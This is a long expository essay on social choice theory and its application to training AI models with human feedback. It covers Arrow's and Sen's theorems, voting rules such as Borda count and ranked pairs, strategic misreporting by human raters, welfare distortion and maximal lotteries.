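1. Suppose every voter ranks B either first or last. The collective ranking must then do so too. If it instead had A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, every voter could move C above A without changing how they rank either of them against B. By independence, A would stay at least level with B, and B with C, so A would be at least level with C. But every voter now prefers C to A, and unanimity requires C to be higher.
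2. Now start with B last on every ballot, and so last collectively. Move it to the top of one ballot after another. By the end B is first collectively, and by step 1 it can never be in the middle. So a single voter's change must take B from the bottom to the top.
3. Let this pivotal voter rank A above B and B above C. Voters who have already moved B keep it first, the rest keep it last, and all of them rank A and C as they like. The votes on A against B are the same as just before the pivotal change, when B was last, so A comes above B. The votes on B against C are the same as just after it, when B was first, so B comes above C. The result therefore has A above C, even if every other voter prefers C. By independence, this holds wherever the voters place B.
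4. Running the argument with C in B's role shows that some voter dictates the order of A and B. The pivotal voter changed that order in step 2 while nobody else's ballot changed, so the dictator must be the pivotal voter.

### What follows for AI training

Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can train AI models through RLHF while treating every rater equally. This does not rule out every voting rule. Borda count and ranked pairs both treat raters equally and meet all of Arrow's conditions except independence. Arrow's theorem also leaves open the possibility of singling out one rule by other axioms. The economist Eric Maskin weakened independence so that the ranking of A and B may also depend on how many options voters place between them, and showed that this version can be used to single out Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls results like Arrow's "suggestive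 but not directly dispositive" for RLHF.

Mishra also wants developers to disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model and its training, and notes that OpenAI's system cards did not report one. This is a good recommendation even without Arrow's theorem, because the same ballots can give answer 1 under one rule and answer 2 under another. But an auditor would not learn much from the rule's name alone. Jury size, majority labels and near-duplicate answers can all change which answer wins under the same loss function, so a useful disclosure would have to cover them as well. For the same reason, Mishra's simplest solution, that all developers agree on one rule, would not be enough to make their models consistent.

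### Sen's theorem and private choices

Mishra's claim that universal alignment is impossible relies on a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen wanted a rule to leave some private matters to the individual, such as the colour of one's own walls. His condition of minimal liberalism assigns a pair of options to each of at least two people, and the rule may never choose the option in a person's pair that the person likes less. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both this condition and unanimity for every possible profile. The proof doesn't require independence or a collective ranking.

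In Mishra's example, the three outputs are that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, and reports an inconsistency. B's choices are consistent, because they rule out outputs 1 and 3 and nothing rules out output 2. Letting A decide between 1 and 3 would not change this.

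If B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, with A deciding between 1 and 3 and B between 2 and 3, there is a contradiction:

- A prefers 3 to 1, which rules out 1.
- B prefers 2 to 3, which rules out 3.
- Both prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out 2.

In Sen's original story about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to have to read it, and would least like nobody to read it. If each has the right to decide whether he reads the book, the acquaintance will read it, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

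The theorem thus shows that rights and unanimity conflict for some sets of preferences. But for the rankings Mishra gives, a rule can respect both raters' rights and unanimity. The theorem does not imply Mishra's broader claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

The example also fits private rights poorly, since what a model tells everyone about a party is not one rater's private business. Whether the model swears in a user's own conversations is closer to a private choice, like the colour of a wall, and a developer can leave it to the user. Other people may still object to what the user chooses, but the developer can protect that choice by ignoring preferences about other people's conversations, even unanimous ones.

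Mishra recommends aligning models narrowly with particular groups of users, but a smaller group avoids the conflicts in Sen's and Arrow's theorems only if its members' preferences are more alike. Sen's theorem applies to as few as two people, as does Arrow's when they have at least three options. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, expect smaller groups to agree more, which is a better reason for narrow alignment than either theorem.

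### Weakening independence

Most voting theorists respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, the requirement that the ranking of two answers depend only on how voters rank those two. Reward learning that follows Borda count has already given it up. On Mishra's profile, Borda count ranks answer 2 above answer 1, but it would reverse them if answer 3 were removed. Whoever chooses the other answers can therefore affect the result, as with clones. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who misreport their preferences, and its proofs also link misreporting to violations of independence.

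In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) argue that independence is too strict. Suppose two of three voters prefer A to B, and all three rank C last. Ranking A above B is reasonable. If only C then moves, so that the ballots become ABC, BCA and CAB, each voter still ranks A and B in the same order, but the three options are now in symmetrical positions. A rule that treats voters and options equally and avoids cycles can't rank any of them above another.

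One proposal is to rank A above B only if A's advantage over B exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how voters rank A against B, while the standard may also depend on how they rank other options. A third option can therefore remove the ranking of A over B but never reverse it. Several voting rules work this way, including a version of ranked pairs.

Reward models can't easily use this solution. Holliday and Kelley point out that weakening independence in this direction still leads to impossibility theorems unless the rule may also leave some pairs unranked. On Mishra's profile, a rule might rank 2 above 3 and 3 above 1 but leave 1 and 2 unranked. A reward model can't do this, because if it scores 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, it has to score 2 above 1. A developer could apply such a rule to candidate answers when the model responds, but would then need a way to choose among those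 that no other answer defeats.

A rule that keeps full independence and allows gaps in the ranking can give individual voters a veto. Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that if a rule avoids cycles, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, some voter has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as voters. Chatbots meet that last condition because they have far more possible answers than raters. Supermajority rules avoid individual vetoes when options are few, but the threshold soon becomes impractical as options are added. To prevent cycles among m options, a rule must require more than (m−1)/m of the vote. With three answers the threshold is two-thirds, so the 75% and 70% majorities in Mishra's profile would stand and the 55% majority would not. With ten answers it is 90%, and none of the three would stand.

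Korinek and Balwit accept gaps in society's preferences and would have AI systems follow those preferences only where there is broad agreement, for example that saving lives is desirable. They see human rights as one way to write such agreement down. This avoids inventing a collective preference that doesn't exist. But a chatbot still has to do something when a user asks a contested question, and its behaviour then depends on the developer's default or on some other political process.

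### Restricting the allowed preferences

Majority cycles arise only when preferences differ in certain ways. Suppose answers differ only in how cautious they are, and each rater has a favourite level of caution and likes an answer less the further it is from that level. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority votes always produce a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

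Mishra's raters don't fit this pattern. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, says that the three rankings in the standard majority cycle, which are also Mishra's, are not single-peaked in any arrangement of the options. Nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last, but each of these answers is some rater's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle.

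Hollender and Kraiczy compare linear preferences over answers' features with restricted domains of this kind. The restriction weakens quickly as features are added. A single feature allows only two opposite rankings, so majorities can't form a cycle. With two features, three answers that don't lie on a straight line can be ranked in all six orders, including Mishra's three.

A developer can't throw away the ratings whenever they don't fit the required pattern. Holliday and Kelley say the same of elections, since no constitution could cancel a result because the ballots fail a mathematical test. Discussion among raters may help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But raters who discuss their answers no longer judge independently, which weakens the argument from the jury theorem.

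### Using strength of preference

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose each of Mishra's raters values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and their second somewhere in between. The average value could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55 for answer 1, from 0.45 to 0.75 for answer 2, and from 0.25 to 0.70 for answer 3, so any of the three could be the best.

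Adding up these values satisfies unanimity and independence. But Sen proved that numerical values don't avoid the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. One way to make them comparable is to set everyone's best answer to 1 and worst to 0, but then irrelevant answers can affect the result again, because adding a terrible answer to the list raises the values of the others.

If an odd number of raters grade each answer on a shared scale, ranking the answers by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. But this rule can go against a majority. Suppose three raters give answer A grades of 5, 3 and 2, and answer B grades of 4, 4 and 1, respectively. Two of them prefer A, but B has the higher median, 4 to 3. The raters also have to mean the same thing by each grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their thresholds for giving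 each grade may differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

### Randomizing

A rule can also pick a rater at random and use that person's ranking. On Mishra's profile, answer 1 comes first 30% of the time, answer 2 comes first 45% of the time, and answer 3 comes first 25% of the time. The chosen rater is a dictator for that draw, but every rater has the same chance of being chosen. The rule respects unanimity, and the probability that answer 1 ranks above answer 2 stays at 55% wherever raters place answer 3.

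Drawing a rater at random and giving that rater's preferred answer suits language models, which already produce answers at random. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any single answer leaves out considerations on one side. A drawback is that two users can get different answers to the same question. Also, if 1% of raters most prefer a dangerous answer, the model gives it 1% of the time. More selective lotteries, such as maximal lotteries, base the probabilities on majority margins instead of drawing a rater.

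### Measuring the violations

In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) rate how closely a rule satisfies two of Arrow's axioms on a particular profile, with 1 as the best score, rather than asking only whether it ever violates an axiom. They contrast this approach with Mishra's focus on what no rule can achieve perfectly.

For independence, they remove each option in turn, run the rule again and count how many of the remaining pairs change order, as a share of the most that could. Subtracting the average share from 1 gives the score. For unanimity, they find the pair on which the fewest voters agree with the collective ranking. If that share is α and is below one half, the score is α/(1−α). Otherwise it is 1. On Mishra's profile, the scores are:

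| Rule | Ranking | Independence | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ranked pairs | 2, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Instant runoff | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Plurality | 2, 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Any ranking of these answers goes against at least one of the three majorities, so no rule that follows the majority between two options can score above 0.67 on independence. Borda count and ranked pairs go against only the narrowest majority, 55 to 45. Instant runoff and plurality go against the 70% who prefer answer 3 to answer 1.

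Sana and colleagues also used their measures to compare five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections. Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. In one 2022 election, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1.00 for unanimity, while the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73 and 0.44.

These results are weaker evidence for Borda count in AI training. Most of the elections had six to nine candidates, whereas a language model can produce many near-copies of one answer, which Borda count handles badly. The unanimity score also rewards majority rule. The single transferable vote is partly meant to give sizeable minorities some of the seats, which the score doesn't measure. Sana and colleagues avoid calling the two axioms "fairness" criteria because stability and majority rule can conflict with proportional representation. Their quantitative version of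 Arrow's theorem restates the original in terms of the scores and doesn't limit how close to 1 a non-dictatorial rule can come.

### Choosing which axiom to give up

Dai and Fleisig consider it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is unworkable. They argue that the desirable axioms depend greatly on the decision being made. Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that some choices don't call for all of them.

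A developer has more reason to protect independence, or at least to limit the effect of clones, when training a reward model than when holding a vote on principles. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that in the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to the choice between Bush and Gore because Nader was on the ballot, while their opinions of Abraham Lincoln were not. If people vote on a fixed list of principles for an AI constitution, every principle on the list is a real option, like Nader. In reward training, the other answers are usually samples that no user will ever see, which makes them more like Lincoln. Their positions in a ranking may still be a sign of how strongly raters feel, but it is harder to justify letting them decide the result.

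Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer Borda count to ranked pairs, since both violate independence and meet the other four conditions. They differ on a further axiom, independence of clones. Nicolaus Tideman designed ranked pairs so that adding clones would not change the result, and Borda count badly fails that test. But choosing ranked pairs for this reason means deciding that clones matter more than, say, the simplicity of training on an ordinary loss function.

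Dai and Fleisig's advice also requires a developer to know what kind of decision a prompt involves. Explaining a vaccine's side effects involves style, facts and a judgment about how much to reassure the user. A rule that suits one of these may be wrong for another, and a rater comparing two answers usually gives a single verdict on all three.

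## Raters who misreport their preferences

All the rules discussed so far treat raters' reports as honest, but a rater can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the colour example, red beats blue under Borda count by 7 pairwise wins to 6, although three of the five people put blue first. If one of those three falsely ranks red last, red drops to 6 and ties with blue. If two of them do, blue wins by 6 to 5. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, so Borda count is not strategyproof.

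### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible set of rankings, always pick a single winner, and give at least three options a chance of winning. Any such rule either has a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences.

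The theorem does not cover votes between two options, where majority rule is strategyproof because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. It also doesn't show how often lying benefits a voter, or whether voters know enough about each other to lie successfully. It need not hold if everyone's preferences fit a restricted pattern, such as being single-peaked.

Lotteries do little to avoid this problem. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to RLHF. A rule limited to two options can't choose a third even when everyone prefers it, so a lottery that must also respect unanimity has to pick a dictator at random.

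A reward model produces scores instead of a winner, so the original theorem does not apply to it directly. But theorists have found similar limits for other outputs. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) covers rules that return a whole ranking. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) covers groups that judge several issues at once, and proves that a rule nobody can manipulate must settle each issue using only people's judgments on that issue. A reward model with shared features does not meet this condition, because rating one answer changes the scores of others.

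### Averages and medians

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which raters score an answer from 0 to 10. One rater thinks it deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to the 3 this rater wanted. The median is 6 in both cases.

The median resists misreporting because it depends on how many reports lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. A rater who wants a lower score is already below the median, so reporting an even lower number changes nothing. Reporting above the median could only raise it.

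The other two raters could respond to the lie by each reporting 9, which would raise the mean to 6, the score they wanted. But the developer would then have scores of 0, 9 and 9 from people whose real opinions were 3, 6 and 6, and would think they disagreed far more than they do.

Conitzer and colleagues say the median protects against misreporting provided that a rater only wants to bring it closer to their own rating. But in AI training, a rater may care more about which answer the model gives. Suppose one of three raters honestly scores answer A at 6 and answer B at 5. The other two give A scores of 2 and 9, and B scores of 7 and 8. The medians are 6 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. If the first rater instead gives A a 10, A's median rises to 9 and A wins.

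### Medians of several features

Reward models create a further difficulty because they combine many features. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a pair of answers that show the problem. The features could be brevity and detail, with answer A having 0.5 of each and answer B having 0.75 of brevity and no detail. Suppose a developer learns how much weight each of three raters gives to each feature, and takes the median of each weight:

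| Rater | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Median weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, A wins, as raters 2 and 3 prefer. But if rater 1 claims a weight of 4 on brevity, the median weight on brevity rises to 4, and B wins by 3 to 2.5. It is still hard for a rater to move a median in the direction they want when their own weight is already on that side of it. But the choice depends on how the two medians compare, and rater 1 will accept more weight on brevity than they want in order to get less detail.

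Averaging the weights is no safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate existing methods that learn rewards for different raters, whether those methods maximise average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off rater. In their most extreme case, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and an average-based method picks an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone. To do this, the rater must claim a weight as large as all the other raters' weights combined. With three or more raters, putting everyone's weights on the same scale would block this particular attack.

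### A learner that resists lying

Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice worth almost 1, with every other answer worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice gives an average welfare of nearly 1, but choosing one rater's favourite gives about 0.1, even if that rater is picked at random. A rule limited to two fixed answers may exclude the shared choice.

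To avoid this result, they assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so exaggeration is useless. A rater who likes a feature already counts on the positive side, and can't turn a negative median positive whatever they report. In the example above, the developer could choose an answer with 0.75 of brevity and 0.5 of detail, which no rater would like less than A or B. But real answers often can't be both shorter and more detailed, so assuming independence is a strong assumption.

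Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make those comparisons most probable.)
2. Draw a region of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Work out every set of median weights that these regions allow.
4. Choose the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable of those medians.

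If the developer knew the raters' weights exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy. Because the weights are estimates, errors can change a median's sign, and a lie might occasionally correct such an error in the rater's favour. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, C is a constant, and κᵢ is larger when rater i's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. With 1,000 comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is 0.1 for ten features but 0.88 for 768, the number in the test of linear rewards described earlier. The method therefore suits a few contractors who label a great deal better than a large public whose members each label a little.

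Using medians can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the policy approaches the best one as raters and comparisons are added, but their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight. That assumption fails when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6. The method would then promote a feature that lowers average welfare, however many raters took part.

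### Random dictatorship with linear preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) take another approach in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They work within linear social choice, where raters value answers by weighted sums of known features, and treat a deployed model as facing a series of choices between two answers. They prove that random dictatorship, in which the model follows the reported preferences of one rater picked by lottery, is strategyproof in this setting and respects unanimity. A rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and then they want the model to follow their real preferences, so they gain nothing by misreporting. The developer has to fix each rater's chance of selection before seeing the reports.

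A developer could implement this by fitting a model for every rater and choosing one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace this lottery, because a language model's answers are already random. That model gives each rater the same total expected welfare as the lottery, or as close to it as the developer likes, though it may differ from the lottery on individual choices.

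Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules that choose between each pair of answers by a vote. Raters report only which answer they prefer, so they can't exaggerate, and extra support for an answer never hurts it. Majority vote on each pair also belongs to this family, as does ordinary RLHF if raters' labels contain no noise and the model later faces the same mix of pairs that the raters saw.

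This result is consistent with the colour example, in which lying helped under Borda count. A person who prefers blue and falsely ranks red last is lying about red against green. If the model later has to choose between red and green, the lie makes it choose green more often, even though that person prefers red. If it picks one colour from all three, the lie can help blue win without this drawback. A chatbot composing an answer has far more than two options, so the result offers less protection there than it may seem to.

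Random dictatorship can also lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group cares strongly about something that most people weakly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in calculations using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. Those calculations estimate how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof rule, not how many people would lie under a rule that isn't strategyproof.

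### Whether raters have reasons to lie

Conitzer and colleagues take strategic feedback seriously because a developer who expects it can no longer assume that ratings are honest. They acknowledge that voters have less incentive to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will combine the votes, but they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. Relying on it also conflicts with Mishra's proposal that developers disclose their voting rules, since a rater who knows the rule can more easily work out which lie would help.

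Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are many answers and the output is a score. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems than strategic raters. Planning a lie is harder when it will affect thousands of answers the rater hasn't seen. But a score does not by itself make one rater's influence negligible, because the last step of training can magnify small differences in score.

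Suppose one rater supplies 2.5% of the labels, the average share for OpenAI's 40 contractors, and the other labels split evenly between two styles. This rater, if honest, would choose the first style 60% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that uses both styles equally, the trained model would then use the first style about 52% of the time. If the rater always chose that style instead, the figure would rise to 62%. If 70% of the other labels already favoured the first style, misreporting would barely change how often the model uses it.

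Dai and Fleisig's view fits paid contractors best. Most contractors have little reason to care how a model discusses politics, but they have reasons to work quickly and keep their jobs. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers could encourage a contractor to give the expected answer instead of an honest one. Taking the median would not correct this if most contractors did this.

Members of the public who volunteer to shape a model may care much more about the result than contracted professionals do. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives for honest labelling typically assumes such professionals. For ordinary users, it proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and judging the quality of their labels by which answers they choose. This could catch careless users, but it would miss someone who answers ordinary questions honestly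 and lies only on political ones. It could also reduce the influence of someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

Other proposals change the rewards for honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that each submit a reward model and can gain by making it more extreme than their real preferences, and it designs payments to remove that advantage. Payments are easier to arrange with companies than with thousands of volunteers. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) avoids payments by adjusting raters' weights over time to favour the most accurate. This makes sense for factual questions, but a question of values may have no accepted answer to measure accuracy against.

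### Multiple accounts and public leaderboards

A member of the public can also vote more than once by using several accounts. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands at a faculty meeting.

A strategyproof rule need not be false-name-proof. In the example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater could not move the median by lying. With two extra accounts that also report 3, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Random dictatorship has the same weakness. If 100 people have one account each, everyone has a 1% chance of being selected, but a person who opens nine more accounts has about a 9% chance. A developer that invites public votes therefore needs some way to check identities, whichever of these rules it uses.

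Public rankings of AI models show how raters could misreport their preferences. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose between answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that an attacker who could tell which model wrote an answer needed roughly a thousand votes to alter the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The January 2025 version of the paper includes a note from Chatbot Arena saying that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its actual leaderboard.

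Some outsiders have a financial motive to misreport their preferences. A betting market listed by Polymarket Explorer in *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) paid out according to which model led a vote-based leaderboard. One bettor publicly claimed to have profited by manipulating the votes, and the leaderboard's operator pointed to its defences. The claim is evidence that people see an opportunity, but it does not establish that false votes changed the ranking.

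Votes can distort a ranking even when nobody intends it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models it examined moved by five places. Careless votes are hard to detect because they often look like votes that reflect personal taste. The paper suggests asking voters to explain their choices, which would discourage careless voting but make taking part more work.

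## Welfare loss and randomized voting rules

Even an honest comparison shows only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much. In an earlier example, 51 raters with a slight preference outvoted 49 with a strong one. Each of those raters chose consistently, but real people sometimes change their choices, especially between answers they value almost equally. A developer can learn something from these changes about how strongly people feel, though usually not enough to find the answer with the highest average welfare.

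### How comparisons hide intensity

Suppose each rater values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model. The chance of choosing y over y′ is σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where u is the rater's value for an answer and η, the steepness, sets how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. Take η to be 4, and a population with two groups:

| Share of raters | Preference | Chance of choosing y | Contribution to y's vote |
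|---|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | y by 1 | 98.2% | 31.8% |
| 67.6% | y′ by 0.25 | 26.9% | 18.2% |

The pooled vote is 50 to 50, though average welfare is about 0.155 higher under y (0.324 × 1 − 0.676 × 0.25). A population in which nobody cares either way would also split evenly, but its average welfare would be the same under either option. A researcher can't tell the two populations apart by asking more people one question each.

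This happens because the curve σ flattens out. The first group's preference is four times as strong as the second's, but it moves each rater's voting probability only about twice as far from an even split. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward when raters differ, so neither RLHF nor direct preference optimization can be relied on to maximize it.

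### How large the loss can be

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured welfare loss by distortion, the worst-case welfare ratio described earlier, and allowed each method unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half of the achievable welfare.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Extend the example to 100 answers. The 32.4% value y at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value y at 0 and every other answer at 0.25. Every pair of answers now splits the raters evenly, so no rule can find y except by luck. Always giving y would produce an average welfare of 0.324, but picking at random produces 0.171, which is 1.9 times worse. Making the majority's preference weaker, adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties and adding more answers pushes the ratio up towards

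$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

No rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee distortion below this expression, which is close to η/2 when η is large. RLHF without the drift penalty always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most the square of that expression and grows at least as fast as η.

| Steepness η | Chance of picking the better answer when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for unpenalized RLHF |
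|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent. A perfectly consistent rater gives the same answer whether their preference is strong or slight, so the votes contain no information about intensity. Older work on distortion assumed such raters, and under that assumption Borda count has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose their least favourite answer over their favourite about 1% of the time. That corresponds to an η of 4.6 and a best guarantee of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

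These results depend on several assumptions. Everyone's values must lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, and everyone must have the same η. A careless rater with an η of 2 and a gap of 1 makes the same choices as a careful one with an η of 4 and a gap of 0.5, so carelessness would look like a weak preference in the analysis. The theory also treats each prompt separately, which leaves out the problem of scoring unseen answers. Finally, it assumes raters are a random sample of the users.

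### The effect of the drift penalty

Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η when the trained model has to stay near the starting model. In their construction, there are three possible answers, a, b and c. With η at 4, suppose 94% of raters value c at 1, a at 0.25 and b at 0, while the other 6% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Against c, b wins 7.6% of comparisons and a wins 7.5%. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a, although a is worth 0.235 on average and b only 0.06. This does no harm as long as the model can answer c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the trained model has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b. With η at 10, the same construction can make the chosen answer's average value about 1/640 of the alternative's.

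The example depends on raters often judging an answer that the model hardly ever gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch. They studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards and found that its distortion grows only in proportion to η if the compared answers are drawn from the starting model's distribution. This is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The result is a substantial defence of RLHF, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on the answers their model actually produces.

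### Asking each rater twice

A second comparison from the same rater can reveal preferences that a single comparison can't. In the example with y and y′, suppose each rater compares the two answers twice, independently. About 36% would choose y both times, against 25% if nobody cared either way. But a population split evenly between people who prefer y by 0.40 and people who prefer y′ by 0.40 would also produce 36%, and its average difference in value between the answers is zero. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves more generally that two populations can give identical results over a fixed number of repeats even though their average values rank the answers in opposite orders.

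Different questions can reveal more than repeated ones if answers share features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear social choice model and assumes that the developer can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per rater is then enough to find the average weights, and so the answer with the highest average welfare. This is consistent with the earlier limit because the model assumes that every rater's list of weights has the same overall size, which fixes how much each person cares.

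One comparison per rater still can't show how unequally an answer would affect people. Suppose half of one population wants blunter answers and half wants gentler ones, while another population is divided in the same way over detail. Any single question splits both populations evenly. Two questions per rater can tell them apart if the first answer is blunter and more detailed in one question, and blunter and less detailed in the other. People who care about bluntness choose the first answer both times or neither time, while people who care about detail choose it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison if raters also say whether their preference is strong. A developer could then avoid answers that please most people but are terrible for a few.

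The developer must record which comparisons came from the same person and use a rule that uses that information. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit still applies to some rules, however many comparisons each rater gives. These include Borda count and any other rule that treats a Condorcet loser (an answer that loses to every other by majority vote) no better than a random draw would. Signals that are easier to collect may also help. Halpern and colleagues mention decision time, which can indicate how strongly a rater feels.

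### Maximal lotteries

When each rater makes only one comparison, a randomized voting rule can achieve the best possible guarantee on welfare loss. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. This margin is the share of raters who prefer an answer drawn from the first distribution minus the share who prefer one drawn from the second, averaged over draws.

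In Mishra's three-way cycle, answer 1 beats answer 2 by a margin of 0.10, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 0.50, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 0.40. Call the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The lottery must break even against each answer:

- Against answer 1: 0.40p₃ − 0.10p₂ = 0, so p₂ = 4p₃.
- Against answer 2: 0.10p₁ − 0.50p₃ = 0, so p₁ = 5p₃.
- Against answer 3: 0.50p₂ − 0.40p₁ = 0, which these values satisfy.

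Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer 1 gets the highest probability because answer 3, which beats it, loses heavily to answer 2.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so blue wins in the colour example. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that this is the only lottery rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Under the adapted independence condition, the comparison between two lotteries depends only on the answers in them, but removing an answer can still change the winning lottery. Without answer 3, for example, answer 1 would go from 50% to 100%.

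More support can also make an answer less likely to be chosen, a fault that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lists among the rule's properties. For the 23 voters in the first example, the maximal lottery gives A 27%, B 64% and C 9%. If the two voters who rank the answers C, B, A move A above B, A's probability falls to 20%. This happens because the change weakens B, which helps C, and C beats A.

### Nash learning from human feedback

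A developer can't list every possible answer and solve equations for them. Nash learning from human feedback, which Remi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards the same solution. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which looks at two answers and predicts the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. Training then treats alignment as a game between two policies:

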